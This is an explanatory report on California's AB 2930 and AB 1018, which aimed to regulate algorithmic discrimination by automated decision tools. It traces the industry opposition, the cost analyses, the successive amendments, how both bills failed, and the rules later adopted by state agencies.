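The Senate staff's analysis for July 2 lists 26 opponents and 12 supporters. Twenty of the opponents came from health care, insurance or finance, and coalitions from those industries asked for exemptions, arguing that other laws already regulated them. The Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, objected that the bill required assessments of "any" tool, however low its risk.

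Google thought the best way to hold people and software to a single standard was to clarify existing civil rights laws where necessary. It asked Bauer-Kahan to replace "unjustified" with "unlawful" and to cover only tools that "result in" discrimination, not those that "contribute to" it. She made the first change but not the second.

The difference matters when a person makes the final decision. If a biased score influences a recruiter to reject someone unlawfully, the score has contributed to discrimination, but the company could argue that the recruiter's judgment caused it. Google also warned that even a definition tied to existing law would cause confusion by adding another way to enforce that law. Yet it accepted that laws could require assessments, governance programs and transparency, and punish companies that failed to provide them, which put it closer to Bauer-Kahan on that point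 than its place on the list suggests.

The June amendments removed the word "unjustified", which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had criticized, but EFF stayed on the list of opponents, along with ACLU California Action, the ACLU's lobbying arm in the state. The Senate analysis does not give either group's reasons. Neither group belonged to the business coalition, and their opposition is not evidence that they shared its arguments.

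### CCIA and the opposition lists

An Assembly committee listed CCIA among the bill's opponents in April. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list for July 2 and the Senate floor analyses in August did not include CCIA, but the lists are too unreliable to show that it had dropped its opposition.

CalChamber, which led the coalition, and the technology trade group TechNet are also missing from the same Senate lists, but CalMatters records both as opposing the bill on July 2, the day of the hearing. The August floor analyses name Google as an opponent in their text but omit it from their lists.

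CalMatters also lists CCIA as opposed, but the entry is undated and does not establish that CCIA took part in the hearing. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records that the committee had 65 bills on its agenda at that hearing. Senator Thomas Umberg, the chair, allowed each side two main witnesses per bill, with two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position.

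CCIA had issued its own statement on AB 331 but is not known to have issued one on AB 2930. Its April 23 announcement of testimony did not mention AB 2930, although the Assembly Judiciary Committee voted on the bill that day.

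## The August 2024 cuts, the bill's failure and its successor

On August 5, 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee placed AB 2930 on its suspense file, where it holds costly bills while it decides which can advance. AB 331 had gone no further than the Assembly's version of that list. On August 15, the committee approved AB 2930 4–2, but only with amendments that removed most of what it covered.

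### What the bill would have cost

The committee's staff analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, was mainly about what the bill would cost government, both as an enforcer and as a user of automated tools. It included these estimates:

- **Courts:** $14.7 million in the first year and about $13.3 million a year afterward. Courts use such tools to assess defendants before trial, to inform sentencing and to recommend reductions in court-ordered debt.
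- **CPPA:** $3.0 million in the first budget year, $4.3 million in the second and $2.0 million a year after that, with seven permanent staff.
- **CRD:** somewhere between the low millions and the low tens of millions a year, mostly for handling complaints.
- **Other state agencies and local agencies:** tens of millions of dollars a year for each agency, with a local total that "may be in the billions".

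The last estimate is by far the largest, and the staff gave no breakdown. Ten million dollars for each of California's 540 counties and cities would total $5.4 billion, but the bill applied only to agencies that developed or used these tools, and a small town with one screening program was unlikely to have spent as much as Los Angeles. Another version of the analysis put the CPPA's costs in the tens of millions a year, several times the agency's own estimate, so the staff's other rough figures may also have been too high.

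The staff also questioned whether California needed the bill, writing that the state could probably address the problem through its existing anti-discrimination laws. This was also the coalition's first objection. The staff worried that the bill might permit some discrimination that was otherwise illegal, because it allowed a company to keep using a tool once it had "mitigated" a risk by its own standards. That concern is hard to reconcile with a clause in the bill under which its remedies did not replace those in other laws.

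The CPPA was mainly concerned that the bill overlapped with the agency's own draft rules. A business covered by both would have had to follow two similar but separate sets of requirements, which the agency expected to cause confusion and lawsuits. Proposition 24, which created the CPPA, allows only legislation that furthers the proposition's purposes, so a court might have had to decide whether parts of AB 2930 were valid.

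The coalition had warned of the same confusion, but the CPPA wanted a different remedy. In a July 11 memo, CPPA staff recommended supporting the bill if Bauer-Kahan let the agency enforce all of it, extended the opt-out to decisions in which a tool played a substantial role, and tightened the exemptions for cybersecurity tools and public records. The staff also asked that companies be allowed to satisfy AB 2930 with an equivalent assessment done under another law, the only request that would clearly have helped businesses.

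### The August 15 amendments

The committee deleted twelve of the bill's thirteen listed areas, leaving only employment. Landlords, lenders, hospitals, insurers, schools and utilities now had duties under the bill only as employers. The bill still applied to hiring, firing, pay, promotion and some automated allocation of tasks, so it still covered the retailer's résumé screener.

The amendments also removed state and local agencies from the definitions of developer and deployer. Decisions about government benefits and penalties still counted as consequential decisions, so a private contractor that scored benefit applications might still have had duties under the bill, but the agency that hired it would not.

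The committee removed the attorney general, local prosecutors and the CPPA as enforcers, leaving the CRD as the only body that could sue. It also deleted the $10,000 administrative fines and the rule that counted each day as a new violation. The coalition got a single enforcer, though it had asked for the attorney general.

The July text had required companies to give their assessments to the CPPA on request. The committee removed that duty without giving the CRD an equivalent power. The CRD could have sued the retailer for using a tool after an assessment found a risk, but the bill gave it no right to see the assessment before suing.

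The committee's summary lists the changes without giving reasons. Cost is a good explanation for removing government users, since the revised estimate lists only the CRD's expenses. It is a weaker explanation for removing private landlords, lenders and hospitals, which would have paid for their own assessments. Dropping them would still have reduced complaints to the CRD, but health care, insurance and finance groups had also asked for exemptions. The summary does not show whether their requests influenced the committee.

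### The August 28 amendments

On August 28 the Senate voted 31–9 to suspend Joint Rule 61, which sets legislative deadlines, and amended the bill again. The vote was procedural, so some of the 31 senators in favor might not have supported the bill itself.

The new text closed the gap in enforcement by letting the CRD investigate possible violations and requiring companies to provide an assessment within 30 days of a request. It also restored the exemption from public records requests and the protection for attorney-client privilege, both of which the committee had deleted.

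The text replaced "automated decision tool" with "automated decision system", using a definition already in state law. The new term covered computation based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification, recommendation or other "simplified output". To be covered, a system had to assist or replace human judgment, and it still had to make the decision or be a substantial factor in it.

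This definition was broader in that it could cover a statistical formula for ranking applicants, even if nobody would call the formula AI, but narrower in that it excluded calculators, databases, spam filters, firewalls and similar software. It did not exclude appointment calendars, the coalition's earlier example, so their status remained unresolved.

The last changes specified that the bill would not reduce employees' rights under other laws or union contracts, and would not authorize any use of a system that another law prohibited. The second provision addressed the Appropriations staff's concern that the bill might legalize some discrimination.

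The coalition's complaints about the civil penalty, the right to cure and local rules still applied to what was left of the bill. The official list of opponents went from 31 organizations on August 16 to 30 on August 28. Hospitals, banks and insurers stayed on the list although the bill now affected them mainly as employers.

### The last night of the session

The bill was ready for a Senate vote on August 29. On August 31, Senator Thomas Umberg, whose Judiciary Committee had approved it in July, asked to move it to the inactive file, where the Senate sets bills aside without a vote. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) puts the move about 15 minutes before the Legislature adjourned. Because the Senate had amended the bill, the Assembly would also have had to approve the new version that night.

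The official history gives no reason for Umberg's request. No explanation from Bauer-Kahan at the time has been found, nor any reaction from CCIA or CalChamber. The bill may have lacked time or votes, its supporters may have disliked what remained of it, or opponents may have persuaded enough senators. It is unclear how much the well-documented industry lobbying against the bill affected the final decision.

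### AB 1018 and the 2025 coalition letters

Bauer-Kahan introduced a successor bill, AB 1018, on February 20, 2025. She had sponsored AB 2930 herself, but AB 1018 had outside sponsors. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025) lists them as the Service Employees International Union's California branch and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group.

AB 1018 restored much of what the Senate had cut and added new duties. CCIA's website carries two coalition letters against it. The first is CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), dated April 15, and it describes a considerably stricter bill than the final AB 2930:

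| | AB 2930, August 28, 2024 | AB 1018, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main private decisions covered | Employment | Employment, housing, education, health care, finance and others |
| Government users | Not covered | Covered |
| System's role in the decision | Makes it or is a substantial factor | Makes or "facilitates" it |
| Opt-out | Only if the system alone decided and an alternative was technically feasible | Any covered decision |
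| Outside auditor | Not required | Required for deployers affecting more than 5,999 people in three years |
| Enforcers | CRD | Attorney general, local prosecutors, CRD and Labor Commissioner |
| $25,000 civil penalty | Discrimination only | Up to that amount for any violation |
| Right to cure | Against injunctions only | None |

The coalition repeated its main 2024 objections about existing law, scope, notices and opt-outs, enforcement and preemption. It reused the appointment calendar and the expansion forecast almost word for word. Both fit AB 1018 better than the original AB 2930, because AB 1018 could cover a system that helped with a consequential decision even if it wasn't built for such decisions.

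The coalition also described AB 2930 more favorably after it failed. It pointed out that the bill had reserved the $25,000 penalty for algorithmic discrimination, a limit the coalition had not mentioned in April 2024, and acknowledged that the bill's opt-out had been more limited. The coalition also said it had offered in 2024 to sponsor a bill clarifying that algorithmic discrimination is discrimination under existing law.

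Its best new argument was about staffing agencies, which may use software to search their own files, job boards or the wider internet for suitable people, many of whom have not applied for anything. An agency cannot notify these people before the search because it does not yet know who they are, and it could not easily send a personal explanation to everyone the software passed over. The coalition suggested a general notice on the agency's website, which would be practical but would not reach people who never visit the site.

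The coalition argued that very few companies, perhaps only one, could do the required audits, and that they could charge inflated prices. That would have been a serious problem given the January 1, 2027, deadline for existing systems. But the coalition also claimed that the audit threshold was low enough to capture every tool, although an employer screening 1,500 applicants a year would have reached only 4,500 in three years, well below the threshold.

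The coalition also argued that opt-outs could make systems more biased. If educated people opt out more often, a system that keeps learning from its users' data will get less data from them. This could happen with a credit model that constantly updates, but not with a résumé screener that its vendor trained once.

On May 1, Bauer-Kahan amended the bill so that its definitions of discrimination applied only to companies' internal assessments. CalChamber's second letter under the same title (2025), dated June 24, called the change helpful but insufficient, because an assessment might still report a "disparate impact" where a court applying existing law would find none. The coalition kept its other objections.

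### A pause in 2025 and a second death in 2026

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50–16 on June 2, 2025, with as many votes in favor as AB 2930 had received. Two Senate committees then approved it. Bauer-Kahan had restored the earlier bill's scope, and BSA, a software trade group that had supported AB 2930, opposed the new bill. BSA's *CA Senate Must Reject 1018 Following Approps Vote* (2025) called it "sweeping legislation".

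On September 12, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan announced that AB 1018 would wait until 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that the delay would allow more talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), she described the pause as a commitment to getting the legislation right, "not a retreat". On September 13, the Senate moved the bill to the inactive file. Unlike AB 2930, it could return, because the two-year session had another year to run.

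The evidence of industry influence is stronger for this delay than for 2024. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that tech industry concerns "helped scuttle" the measure, and TechEquity's Samantha Gordon complained of "massive industry opposition". Neither singled out CCIA.

Bauer-Kahan brought AB 1018 back on August 21, 2026, in a much narrower form. According to the Orange County Business Council's notice *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the amendments removed the detailed impact assessments and outside audits required of developers. Most rights to an explanation, correction or reconsideration now applied only when a decision went against the person. The council called these changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it created new compliance costs and liability.

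The coalition was not satisfied either. In its August 2026 floor alert, on CCIA's website, it called the bill's scope industry's "#1 concern". It wanted the bill to cover only high-risk tools that replace people in consequential decisions, not those that assist them. Under that test, the retailer's screener would be covered when it rejected applicants whom no recruiter considered, but probably not when recruiters read every résumé with the score beside it.

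The coalition's second priority was removing the notices and the rights to correct or appeal. It also wanted enforcement by the attorney general alone and a 60-day right to cure, and cited Colorado as a model for both. Dropping the audits had met one of its major demands from 2025, but these older demands remained.

Health care groups acknowledged in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 1018* (2026) that the bill now treated medical providers differently, but they objected that providers would still have to tell patients when a system had "facilitated" an important decision. They called this requirement unworkable in everyday care. The coalition had made a similar argument in 2024 with its emergency room example.

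The Senate amended the bill again on August 28. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* lists the last action on August 30, when the bill became ready for a final Senate vote. The Senate never held that vote, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that AB 1018 missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead. As with AB 2930, the official history does not explain why the Senate failed to act.

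### The rules California has adopted

Although all three of Bauer-Kahan's bills failed, California now regulates some of these systems through the Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2025. The regulations prohibit employers from using automated systems that discriminate unlawfully and require employers to keep records. They cover the retailer's screener.

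The CPPA's rules also became final in 2025. They require covered businesses to assess certain privacy risks. If these businesses use technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, they must also give notice, explain how the technology works and offer an opt-out, with exceptions. That scope is close to what the coalition wanted for AB 1018. Businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the notice and opt-out duties.

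Writing for CCIA in *California's Legislative Push for Tech Regulation* (2025), State Policy Director Megan Stokes criticized both agencies' definitions as too broad and said CCIA had filed comments on both sets of rules. On AB 1018, she called for regulation that "targets actual risks" and warned that the bill could cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars. She added that the true cost was unknown because state agencies had given contradictory information about their use of AI.

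Stokes also criticized SB 7, a 2025 bill on automated decisions at work that Newsom vetoed. She thought large firms could adapt to it, but objected that it had no exemption for small businesses and would cover low-risk software such as automatic schedulers.

In 2026, Newsom signed a narrower workplace bill, SB 947, as Maxwell (2026) reported on October 2 in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must notify the worker and describe the data used if asked. These limits don't apply to hiring, so they don't cover the retailer's screener.
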